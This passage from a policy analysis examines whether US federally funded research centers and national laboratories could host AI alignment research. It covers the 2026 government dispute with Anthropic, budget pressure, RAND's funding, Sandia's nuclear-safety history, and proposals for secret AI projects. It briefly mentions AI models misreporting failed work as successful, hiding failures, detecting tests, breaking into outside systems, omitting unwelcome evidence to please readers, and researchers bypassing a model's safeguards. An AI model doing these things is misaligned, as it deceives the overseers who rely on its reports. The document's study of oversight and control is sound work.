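FFRDCs depend much more on the government than on AI companies. Federal money pays for nearly all of their research, and a sponsor can decline to renew an agreement or tell a center to stop using a product. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and several national laboratories stood to lose Claude as a result. AI companies have little influence over the centers' budgets, but they control access to the best models and can hire away the people who know how to test them. RAND is a special case, because private donors pay for much of its work on AI.

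### The order to stop using Claude

The dispute began over what the military could do with Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and the Department of Defense had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

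On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

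Anthropic refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing business with the company. OpenAI soon announced it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

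### What the laboratories stood to lose

Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley were then using Claude, and other laboratories may have been too. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* found signs of Claude at the national laboratories in the government's lists of its AI uses, but those lists leave out most research.

Some agencies acted within days. The Treasury moved about 100 software engineers to other companies' tools, and the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after the president's post. The Energy Department said only that it was reviewing its contracts and uses, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions about a phase-out. It is not publicly clear whether Livermore's staff ever lost access.

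Hegseth's ban on contractors gave the laboratories a separate reason to worry. Livermore does some work for the Department of Defense, so its operator does business with the military, as do some of the companies behind that operator. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported in early March that federally funded laboratories did not know whether the ban covered routine tasks such as summarizing papers. Compliance teams were freezing new uses of Claude or separating accounts and data by contract.

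The NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic was also in doubt. Anthropic could keep running its nuclear classifier without the NNSA, but updating it would be harder. When Anthropic announced the classifier in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, it said that it and the NNSA were still evaluating its models together. Neither has said publicly what happened to that work after February.

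### The courts and the June shutdown

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban while the case continued. Her order applied to 17 agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*. The Energy Department posted the court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) on its website, which suggests that the department was one of the 17. The order did not require anyone to use Claude, so a laboratory could still switch to another company for ordinary reasons.

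On June 12 a different part of the government, the Commerce Department, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both for everyone. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to find software vulnerabilities, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Mythos 5 became available again only to US organizations the government had approved. Axios observed that Anthropic was by then on two government lists, as too dangerous for the Pentagon and for foreigners.

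Even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model amid its parent department's dispute with the company, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, June 23, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify for review under Executive Order 14409. The agency may have had other ways to test Mythos 5, but the dispute probably made testing harder.

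On August 27, six months after the directive, Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She ruled for the government on some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. The Energy Department could be one of them if it never went beyond its review.

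A related case had a different result. Hegseth had also excluded Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld that decision 2–1, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its information systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The table shows how the measures stood after both rulings.

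| Measure | Whom it affected | Status after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Anyone doing business with the military | Blocked |
| Risk label under a defense purchasing law | Defense Department and its contractors | Blocked |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Defense Department information systems, including work on them by contractors | In force |

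On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to hear it. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch.

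At the start of December, the Energy Department's laboratories therefore faced no government-wide ban, although their projects for the Pentagon may have to avoid Claude. The Pentagon's own centers are in a more awkward position, because the Pentagon could ask the four that Liu proposed as outside assessors to examine a Claude model while it excludes Claude from its own systems. The centers might be able to test the model lawfully on a separate network, but they would still need their sponsor's agreement.

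### Why safety research is harder to move

An office that uses AI for routine work can usually switch AI companies. The State Department's chatbot already ran on several models, so removing Claude did not shut it down. A safety researcher can't switch as easily, because the research is about a particular model. Suppose a Livermore team has spent a year studying why a Claude model sometimes reports that a crashed simulation succeeded. If the team loses Claude, it can run the same tests on ChatGPT, but the results won't explain what Claude was doing.

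This kind of research needs permission from both the sponsor, which can forbid the use of a model, and the AI company, which can withdraw it. The two may quarrel over something unrelated to the research. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers because of an order about foreigners.

A laboratory that holds a model's weights is less likely to lose access than one that subscribes to a service. Los Alamos has OpenAI's o3 on its own supercomputer, so OpenAI could not cut off access remotely, though the contract might let OpenAI demand the weights back. Livermore had only a subscription to Claude. Access to open models is the most secure, because a laboratory can keep studying any model it has downloaded, but these models are some months behind the best closed ones.

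Cleared laboratories could also have helped to assess the government's argument in the dispute that Anthropic might sabotage Claude or interfere with it after delivery. A laboratory could look for planted behavior in the weights, as the TrojAI teams did, and check whether the installed model had any connection to its developer. But Lin found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. By August the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could reach deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

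That concession could equally be a reason to do more alignment research. If nobody can see why a model behaves as it does, replacing Claude with a competitor's model doesn't solve the problem. A center might hesitate to say so during such a dispute. A study finding that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons would have supported Anthropic's position against the department that sponsors many of the centers.

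### Budget pressure

A sponsor can also change what a center does by cutting its funding. In spring 2025, MITRE announced 442 layoffs in Virginia after the administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts, less than 2% of what MITRE's largest center spends on research in a year. That April, MITRE's contract to run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program came within a day of expiring before the government extended it for 11 months. Security teams around the world rely on the program's public list of software flaws, the standard one in the field, but its funding depended on one agency.

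The national laboratories faced a larger proposed cut that mostly did not happen. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut funding for the Energy Department's Office of Science by 14%, from $8.24 billion to about $7.1 billion. Congress instead provided about $8.4 billion. Some laboratories still lost staff. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado laid off 114 people in May 2025.

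The same budget request included a large increase for nuclear weapons programs. A weapons laboratory such as Livermore, which gets little of its money from the Office of Science, was therefore much less exposed to cuts than an open-science laboratory. This matters for alignment research because the laboratories with the most secure budgets also do the most secret work.

Uncertain budgets can discourage new research even when the final amount is good. A laboratory director who expects a 14% cut is unlikely to hire five alignment specialists, and people with those skills can find work at an AI company while Congress decides.

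### Cheap access to models

Several AI companies have offered their products to the government for almost nothing. Anthropic's price was $1 a year per agency under a government-wide purchasing program, FedScoop reported. The General Services Administration ended that deal after Trump's directive. Companies also supplied models for the AI Jam and under their Genesis Mission commitments.

A discounted price alone probably doesn't make a large laboratory dependent on an AI company. At a hypothetical full price of $40 per person per month, giving Claude to 10,000 people would cost $4.8 million a year, about 0.13% of Livermore's funding. The laboratory could afford that if the discount ended.

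Depending on a company for special access is harder to avoid. An alignment researcher may need an unreleased model, a version without its safeguards, or help from the engineers who trained it, and companies don't ordinarily sell any of these. A company could withhold them after an embarrassing publication without breaking any contract. A laboratory can limit this risk by working with several developers, but that may not help much if all of them dislike critical papers.

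Laboratories using the commercial version of a model can also run into its restrictions. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A laboratory studying dangerous germs might get the same refusals and would have to ask the company for an exception.

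### Staff who move and Budil's complaint about the rules

Kim Budil, Livermore's director, wants people to move more easily between the laboratories and AI companies. In the June 2026 conversation that OpenAI hosted, she said she was glad to see talent go where it was useful, including to the private sector, but that she also needed people to stay. She proposed letting company staff work in the laboratories and laboratory staff work on shared problems at the companies.

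She thought the current rules got in the way. Laboratories spend their time worrying about conflicts of interest and whether every company gets a fair opportunity, she said, and "that model is just dumb in this environment" (OpenAI's *Event Replay*, 2026). In her view, laboratories used to deal with industry mainly by buying services or handing over inventions, but their relationship with a frontier AI company is closer to a collaboration between universities, in which both sides do leading research and both benefit.

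One speaker gave a historical reason for changing the rules. After the Second World War, the government created new institutions and rules on patents, licenses and exports so that companies could use the nuclear energy, radar and computing technology it had developed. With AI, private companies developed the technology, and the government has to work out how to benefit from it. The speaker called this the "inverse problem" and doubted there was as much time to solve it.

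This is a good argument for joint research on fusion or materials, where both sides want the same answer, but a weaker one for testing. If a Livermore scientist compared two companies' models for use on a classified network while discussing a job with one of them, the losing company would have no reason to believe the scientist was honest, even if that were true. Conflict-of-interest rules would require the scientist to disclose the discussions or leave the comparison to someone else.

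The rules on fair opportunity protect smaller companies in a similar way. If a laboratory works closely with one developer for years, its staff learn that developer's tools and may write requirements that only that developer's model can meet. The laboratory might then never test a rival's safer model. Developers also have to trust a laboratory before they will show it their weights, and they would be less likely to trust one where a competitor's employees worked.

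A reasonable compromise would be to relax the rules for joint science and keep them for safety testing. Staff could spend a year at a company and return, as long as they did not evaluate its models for some time afterward. This wait would be a problem for a small laboratory group, where the person who knows a model best may have just returned from its developer.

### RAND's donors

Philanthropists pay for much of RAND's best-known AI work, which raises a different question about its independence. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has long treated the risk of an AI catastrophe as a priority. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

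Politico also reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its requirement that developers of powerful models report to the government. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI was influencing federal policy through an institution with a reputation for neutrality. Some also thought that emphasizing distant catastrophes would distract from present harms and favor the largest AI companies.

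Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Until late 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

RAND replied that its job is to share research and expertise with policymakers. It also states in its AI reports that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Its 2024 study of biological attacks gives that claim some support, because the reassuring findings weren't what a donor worried about AI would have expected.

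Donors have more influence over which questions RAND studies than over how it studies them. Readers can check a published report's methods, but they have nothing to check when nobody funds a report on a topic such as jobs or discrimination. Sponsors shape an FFRDC's agenda in the same way, usually with less public argument. RAND's donors may even have helped alignment research, since they paid for work on loss of control when no agency had publicly asked an FFRDC for it.

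### Who could publish an unwelcome finding?

Suppose a researcher, using no classified information, discovers that a frontier model hides its failures in 3% of difficult tasks. The government has just bought the model for thousands of employees. The table compares what might happen to the finding at four kinds of organization.

| Where the researcher works | Who could stop publication | What the organization might lose |
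|---|---|---|
| FFRDC | Reviewers, or a sponsor or customer with rights under the contract | Future projects and access to the company's model |
| University | Usually nobody, unless an agreement restricts publication | Access to the model, or a grant |
| AI company | Its managers | Sales and government goodwill |
| Government agency | Its leaders or the White House | Political support and cooperation from companies |

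A university researcher would have the most freedom to publish but is the least likely to make the discovery, because doing so might require a version of the model that the company shares with only a few testers. If the researcher signed an agreement to get that version, the company might have the right to see the paper before it is published.

AI companies choose which findings to disclose, and outsiders seldom know what they leave out, though companies sometimes publish findings that make their own products look bad, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Government agencies are vulnerable to changes in policy. In June, the administration reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

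An FFRDC's independence falls between that of a university and that of a government agency. Its researchers are not civil servants, and the laboratories publish many papers about the weaknesses of AI systems in general. A paper about a named product that the sponsor had just bought would be a harder test of that independence. The center's managers might remove the product's name or delay publication for a year without any order from the sponsor.

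The center's researchers would at least have a good chance of being heard in private. Their sponsor relies on them for candid technical advice, and they can discuss classified uses of the model that a professor could not. If the sponsor took the warning seriously, it could demand that the company fix the problem before the model did any damage. Other customers would learn about the problem only if the sponsor or the company chose to tell them.

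## Would they take in alignment research if frontier AI became secret?

The laboratories would probably take in only part of it. If the government classified the best AI models, the laboratories would almost certainly get more work testing those models, since they have cleared staff and secure computers and already do similar work. They would take in much alignment research only if a sponsor made it part of their mission, and no sponsor has publicly done so.

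A government takeover of AI is now politically debated. In June 2026, Adam Thierer argued against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for such control. That October, Ackerman argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs.

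The government could take over by nationalizing the companies, starting a separate government project, or forming a public-private partnership, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

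### The case for absorption

The argument that the laboratories would take in alignment research has four premises:

1. They have secure computers that could run a secret model.
2. They could guard its weights, which universities could not.
3. They have long experience of judging the safety of systems they can't fully test.
4. One of them, Sandia, built a new safety discipline inside a secret weapons program.

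The national laboratories have enough computing power to study a finished model. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, and its two new supercomputers will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the best AI chips would be enough to evaluate a frontier model. However, Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos wrote in November 2025 that the country had little ability to use the most powerful models for important defense work, largely because it lacked the computers and its procurement was too slow. They were asking for a new "AI Factory for Defense Science", so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

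The laboratories are clearly better guarded places to keep model weights than universities, but the government could also send guards and inspectors to a company's own data center and leave the model there. The Federation of American Scientists proposal calls for a new isolated facility for the most sensitive tests and the use of the laboratories' computers for the rest. The laboratories' classified machines would be used only until the new facility was ready.

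**Experience.** *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes how Sandia deals with a risk it can't measure directly. The chance that an accident, such as a fire or plane crash, causes a nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a million. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, Sandia would have to put about three million weapons through accidents without one explosion. Its engineers instead design weapons to fail safely, relying on simple physical facts such as a material's melting point. The designers must prove that the design is safe, and reviewers from inside and outside the organization try to show that it isn't.

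The habit of hostile review would transfer well to AI, but the physics would not, because nobody knows of a property of a neural network that guarantees honesty as reliably as a melting point guarantees that a part will fail in a fire. AI testers have the advantage of being able to copy a model and run it millions of times at little cost. But models can sometimes detect tests, so three million good answers would be weaker evidence of safety than the same number of harmless crashes.

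Sandia's approach is closest to what AI researchers call control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned. For instance, engineers could cut the model off from outside networks, require an approval code it can't produce, and make it shut down if its monitor fails. A weapons laboratory would probably be good at this, but control wouldn't explain why the model was misaligned or how to train a better one.

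### How Sandia made nuclear weapons safer

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to a nuclear explosion. Sandia's investigators found that a switch in the safe position had prevented the explosion, according to reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains government records.

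Engineers had assumed that damaged parts would stop working. After more crashes in the 1960s, including two that spread radioactive material in Spain and Greenland, Sandia tested parts under accident conditions and found that they could behave unpredictably. A government committee set stricter standards in 1968. Sandia created a safety department, and within a few years its engineers had worked out how to keep a weapon inert in an accident. Bombs with the new protection began entering service in 1976.

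No American nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Luck is part of the reason, especially for the years before the new designs, but Sandia's work was a real achievement. Donnell reports that the laboratory still follows the principles it developed then.

Weapons already in service took much longer to fix. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, described the response as "mostly delaying actions" in a history obtained by the National Security Archive. Sandia's engineers took a display of burned and crushed parts to briefings for military and civilian officials. Some officials were furious because they saw the display as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

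Pride was only one reason for the delay. Modifying old weapons cost money, and commanders worried that safety devices would make weapons slower to use. Some of Sandia's managers were also reluctant, because asking for changes implied that the laboratory had made mistakes and because newer weapons would eventually replace the old ones. Because of secrecy, few people outside the program knew enough to object.

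The engineers needed outside help to get further. In 1989 they briefed Senator John Glenn, who took up the issue. Sandia's directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published details. At the end of 1990, 16 years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned the military from loading one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile, onto bombers on alert in peacetime. The government eventually dealt with much of the remaining danger by retiring old weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

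Safety work didn't always make enemies. Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission insisted on better protection against an unauthorized launch of the Polaris missile. The Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise.

The Sandia case is good evidence that people in a secret program can invent a new kind of safety research, but weaker evidence that they would do so for AI. Safety was already part of Sandia's job, because it designed the parts that set off the weapon and its sponsor had always wanted a weapon that would never go off by accident. The danger was also easy to explain, since a senator could look at a burned circuit board and understand the problem in half an hour. A model that subtly misleads its users leaves no such physical evidence.

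The delay is the more worrying part for AI, because many generations of models would be replaced in 16 years. Frequent replacement could also help, since a laboratory could build a fix into the next model instead of modifying thousands of old ones. But people who wanted the next model soon would have the same reasons to resist the fix as the commanders of the 1970s.

Stevens wrote his history for weapons specialists to learn from and hoped to distribute it widely. But it was so detailed that Sandia classified it at a higher level than he wanted. He wrote a shorter version, and the Department of Energy classified that too. Classification could similarly keep the lessons of a secret alignment program from its own researchers.

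### The case against absorption

The opposing argument has five premises:

1. Sponsors pay centers to carry out stated missions.
2. Alignment has no sponsor.
3. Much alignment research needs access to a model's training as well as the finished model.
4. Many of the people who do this research could not get clearances.
5. Results become more trustworthy when many people can repeat them.

The centers would not take in alignment research if they lacked either the money or a mission for it. The other three problems would make any research they did take in worse.

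**Missions.** This premise is broadly right, as the Department of Energy's choice of Genesis projects suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* found that no existing center does the broad evaluation of frontier models that the paper calls for. The Software Engineering Institute works on defense needs, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI for scientific discovery, and the Commerce Department's only center works on cybersecurity. The paper proposes a new center, though, and the law requires anyone who wants one to show that existing centers can't do the job.

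A laboratory's mission can also expand to include safety research. Sandia studied weapons accidents because it was responsible for the weapons, and the NNSA could pay for alignment research on similar grounds if its laboratories came to depend on a secret model. Laboratory-directed research money could fund a small study before then.

Alignment research has some support in Washington, but no sponsor has assigned it to the centers. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made interpretability, control and robustness a priority. Granted AI, a grant-advice company, describes a planned program called AI Forge that would pay for university work on the same three subjects. A nonprofit would run it for the National Science Foundation, CAISI and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

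Training is probably the hardest problem to solve from inside a laboratory. Suppose a model has learned to flatter its users. A team with the finished weights can measure the flattery, look for its cause inside the model, and try to reduce it with extra training. To find out how the flattery arose, the team would want copies of the model saved at different stages of training and the rules that scored its answers. It might also want to repeat part of the training with one rule changed.

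Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than evaluating one. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, on 16,000 chips, about 31 times the upper estimate for an evaluation cluster. By 2025 xAI had a cluster of 200,000 chips. A laboratory could train smaller models to study how flattery develops, but to study it in the secret model, its researchers would have to work with the people who trained that model. This problem would largely disappear if the government trained its models at a laboratory, but the laboratory would then have a far bigger role than storing a copy of the weights.

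Ordinary clearance rules would exclude most foreign researchers, but the government could adopt the lighter vetting that MITRE has suggested, or share the work with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a US-led partnership with allies, mainly because other countries would find it less threatening than a national project. Such a partnership might also let in British or Canadian researchers.

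Americans who could get a clearance might not want one. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs often earn twice the federal pay cap at AI companies, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can pay more than a government agency, but the proposal relies on the freedom to publish to attract researchers who are tired of company secrecy, and a secret program couldn't offer that freedom.

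Outside checks matter a great deal in alignment research because the field is young and researchers still disagree about what their tests measure. A secret program could replace some of these checks by giving the same model to two laboratories and comparing their results. This would catch a programming error or an unlucky sample, but it would be less likely to catch an assumption that both teams shared, particularly if they had trained in the same places and read the same classified reports.

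### Would "safety" still mean the same thing?

Even if a laboratory welcomed alignment research, the military might treat it as a substitute for stricter checks. Khlaaf, the critic of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and Myers West make this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced the engineering meaning of safety with a looser one that makes it easier to put AI into military use.

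In engineering, a system is safe if it keeps the risk of harm below an accepted limit in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays within the limit. At the strictest standard level, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

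AI developers use some of the same words. But Khlaaf and Myers West object that the developers' "safety cases" often aren't based on an agreed limit, and that "red-teaming" a general model reveals little about whether it can do a particular military job. They think talk of an arms race with China has made this seem acceptable. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They say it tested models' capabilities without following traditional safety practice, and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments.

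A model could be perfectly aligned and still be unsafe in their sense. If it sincerely tried to translate an intercepted Arabic message but got a name wrong, an air force could bomb the wrong house. An alignment team's approval of the model would have made the bombing more likely if commanders took it to mean that the translations were accurate.

The best reply is that traditional testing also has a gap, which alignment research could help fill. Even a carefully measured failure rate may be wrong if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Khlaaf and Myers West regard concerns about models undermining their overseers as speculative, but that view has been harder to defend since developers reported models breaking into outside systems without permission.

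The paper's account of the cause is also open to doubt. Officials who want to deploy AI quickly don't need a new definition of safety to do so. The paper quotes Vice President JD Vance saying that the AI future won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the practical warning is sound. A laboratory that studied alignment could reduce the danger by requiring a separate failure rate for each military use and not accepting good alignment results as a substitute. The weapons laboratories are used to numerical limits, so they may be better placed to insist on this than most AI companies.

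### What the proposals would do with alignment research

Several people have designed secure AI projects or new government centers. Most of these designs include alignment research, but few place it in the existing FFRDCs.

An early proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), would make the leading AI companies work together on alignment and train their riskiest models in isolated, government-owned data centers, which the Department of Energy could oversee. Some of these centers would be top secret. The others would mainly support interpretability research and give outside scientists access to the internals of large models. The proposal suggests spending several billion dollars, some of it on models that might be dangerous, so that the government could see problems years before companies could afford to build such models.

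Hastings-Woodhouse gives alignment the most prominence. She takes no position on whether the government should take over frontier AI, but says that if it did, one of the project's main tasks should be to find out how hard alignment is. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work. The project would have to stop if it couldn't make a convincing case that the next step was safe.

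Her safeguards address some of what went wrong after Fowler's letter. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Staff could send objections to a panel of experts outside their chain of command, and a representative would keep them anonymous. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block a new model, whereas the existing board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject.

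A board with binding authority might have forced a decision on the old bombs much sooner. But the members of such a board for AI would need to resist a president who believed China was about to win the AI race. Sandia's engineers eventually got help from a senator and a newspaper, and an AI project might be too secret for either to help.

National laboratories have a small part in this plan. One of them, perhaps Sandia, would develop ways to check whether other countries were obeying a treaty limiting AI. Staff there would need less strict clearances because they wouldn't work with the most powerful models.

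The Federation of American Scientists has published two plans for the Commerce Department, one of which proposes a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. The lab would mainly develop standards and measure what models can do, with some research on interpretability, robustness and control. At full size it might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and several new generations of models could appear in that time.

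The other plan would turn CAISI into a much larger agency, CAISI+, with alignment research as one of its core functions. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's budget of $10 million in 2025. Between 40% and 60% of the staff would do technical research, including alignment. The agency would also test models for deception and power-seeking.

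The table includes two other ideas. Generous and colleagues want an isolated machine for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government publish a scale of AI hazards, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

| Proposal | Place of alignment research | Role of existing centers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Compulsory for the companies, with access for outside scientists | None stated, though the Energy Department could oversee the data centers |
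| Hastings-Woodhouse | Several teams inside the secret project | One laboratory works on treaty verification |
| Federation of American Scientists, new FFRDC | A smaller part of a program on measurement and standards | None, since it would be a new center |
| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ | A core function | Laboratories lend computers |
| Generous and colleagues | Study of rogue AI on an isolated machine | The weapons laboratories lead much of the wider effort |
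| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Loss of control is one of the hazards on the scale | Laboratories help to set the hazard levels |

Only Generous and colleagues come close to assigning this research to an existing laboratory, and they work at one or have ties to it. The others treat the laboratories mainly as a source of computers and specialist knowledge. The laboratories may still be capable of alignment research, since the authors may have passed them over because they wanted a new organization or a sponsor other than the Department of Energy. But a government that followed these plans would probably build its alignment teams elsewhere.

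### Three ways to arrange the work

The government would have to decide how much of the research to make secret. It could ask the centers only to test models, move all alignment research on frontier models into the centers, or keep a core group of cleared researchers who work with researchers outside.

| | Testing only | Wholly inside | Cleared core with an open counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer, which lends the center a copy or gives it access | The secret project or a laboratory | The core holds the secret weights, and anyone can hold released ones |
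| Who sets the questions | The sponsor | The project's leaders | The core and outside researchers, each for their own work |
| What may be published | Perhaps the general method | Very little | All the open work, and some of the core's methods after review |
| Likeliest failure | Testers find a problem but nobody learns its cause | A small group makes a mistake that nobody corrects | Results on released models don't apply to the secret one |

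A hypothetical case shows how the three would differ. An intelligence agency uses a secret model to summarize reports. During training, people gave higher ratings to summaries that agreed with them, so the model has learned to leave out evidence its reader would dislike.

**Testing only** would be the easiest to set up, and current policy is moving toward it, as in the Federation of American Scientists' plan to use four FFRDCs as assessors. A center would have the model summarize the same reports for readers with different opinions, then compare the summaries. If the model left out unwelcome evidence 20% of the time and the agency's limit was 5%, the agency could reject the model or send it back. The developer might then train the model on that test until it passed, and the center couldn't tell whether the omissions had stopped or become harder to detect. The test might never take place if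 the sponsor hadn't thought to ask about flattery.

**Research wholly inside** would give the team a better chance of finding the cause. The team could examine the ratings, retrain the model without them and see whether the omissions stopped. Staff could discuss real intelligence reports, which might differ from anything they could use in a public experiment. This is the strongest arrangement if the team is large, has access to the training and can delay a release. If any of these conditions is missing, the arrangement's weaknesses become serious. A team of ten might settle on the wrong explanation, and the project's leaders, who also want the model in service, would decide whether the team had time to check it. Researchers elsewhere could spend years on a problem the team had already solved.

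**A cleared core with an open counterpart** would try to keep the advantages of both. The core would tell outside researchers, in general terms, that models trained on human ratings may hide unwelcome evidence. Outsiders would look for the same behavior in released models, debate its causes and publish possible remedies. The core would then try the best remedies on the secret model. The university alliances of 1997 worked similarly. AI Forge could supply some of the open research if it goes ahead.

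This arrangement wouldn't be especially expensive. CAISI+ at the top of its estimated range, plus an outside fund as large as Britain's, would cost about $191 million a year, not counting the secure building. That is roughly two thirds of the first year's Genesis awards. Finding the money would probably be easier than finding a sponsor willing to pay for research it doesn't control.

The open half would also need strong models to study, and companies might stop releasing them if the government classified frontier AI. Outside researchers would then have to use old models to work out what was wrong with a much stronger one. Interpretability researchers have sometimes done the reverse, using a stronger model to study a weaker one. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the far weaker GPT-2, it found good explanations for only about 1,000 of 307,200 artificial neurons, according to the Foundation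 for American Innovation.

The core could help by regularly reporting whether outside methods had worked on the secret model, even if it could say only yes or no. The government could also give outside researchers secret models it had replaced. Some of those models would still be too dangerous to release, and an official who wasn't sure whether a model was safe would have little reason to take the risk.
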